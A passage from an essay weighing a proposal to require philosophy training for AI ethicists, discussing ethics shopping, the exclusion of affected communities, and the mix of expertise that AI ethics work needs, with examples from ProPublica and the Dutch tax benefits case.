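The rule would stop a company from presenting its publicist as an ethicist. It would do much less against ethics shopping, because qualified philosophers disagree and a government can pick the ones it likes. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh are professors of philosophy, and they still came away from the European expert group disappointed. They lacked power over the Commission's decisions. Frank and Klincewicz are also philosophers, and the rule they recommend would raise the value of their own training. They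 would be quick to point out such an interest in a company, though it doesn't make them wrong.

They concede the most serious objection, that the rule could exclude people harmed by AI systems. Over 80% of people who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white, while predictive policing falls heavily on people who aren't. They want affected communities included in the conversation but don't say how much weight those communities should have when experts disagree with them. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) objects to this sort of gatekeeping and wants AI ethics to encourage new voices.

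The work also requires more than moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says that it takes an understanding of moral theory and the technology, plus expertise in the many areas of society that AI affects. Hardly anyone has all of these. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides the field into kinds of work that call for different expertise, which suggests choosing people by the task. A philosopher is well placed to explain what makes an unequal error rate unfair, but someone still has to find the error rate, as journalists at ProPublica did for the court software. The Dutch parents knew what the tax authority's letters were doing to their families before any expert did.

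A funder could keep the useful part of the remedy by asking for a trained philosopher on each project that makes claims about right and wrong, without requiring that she lead it. Appointments are harder, because a scholar of algorithmic discrimination may well have a doctorate in law or statistics, and a researcher on loss of control is likely to have one in computer science. If the university applied the remedy strictly, it might have to turn both of them down.
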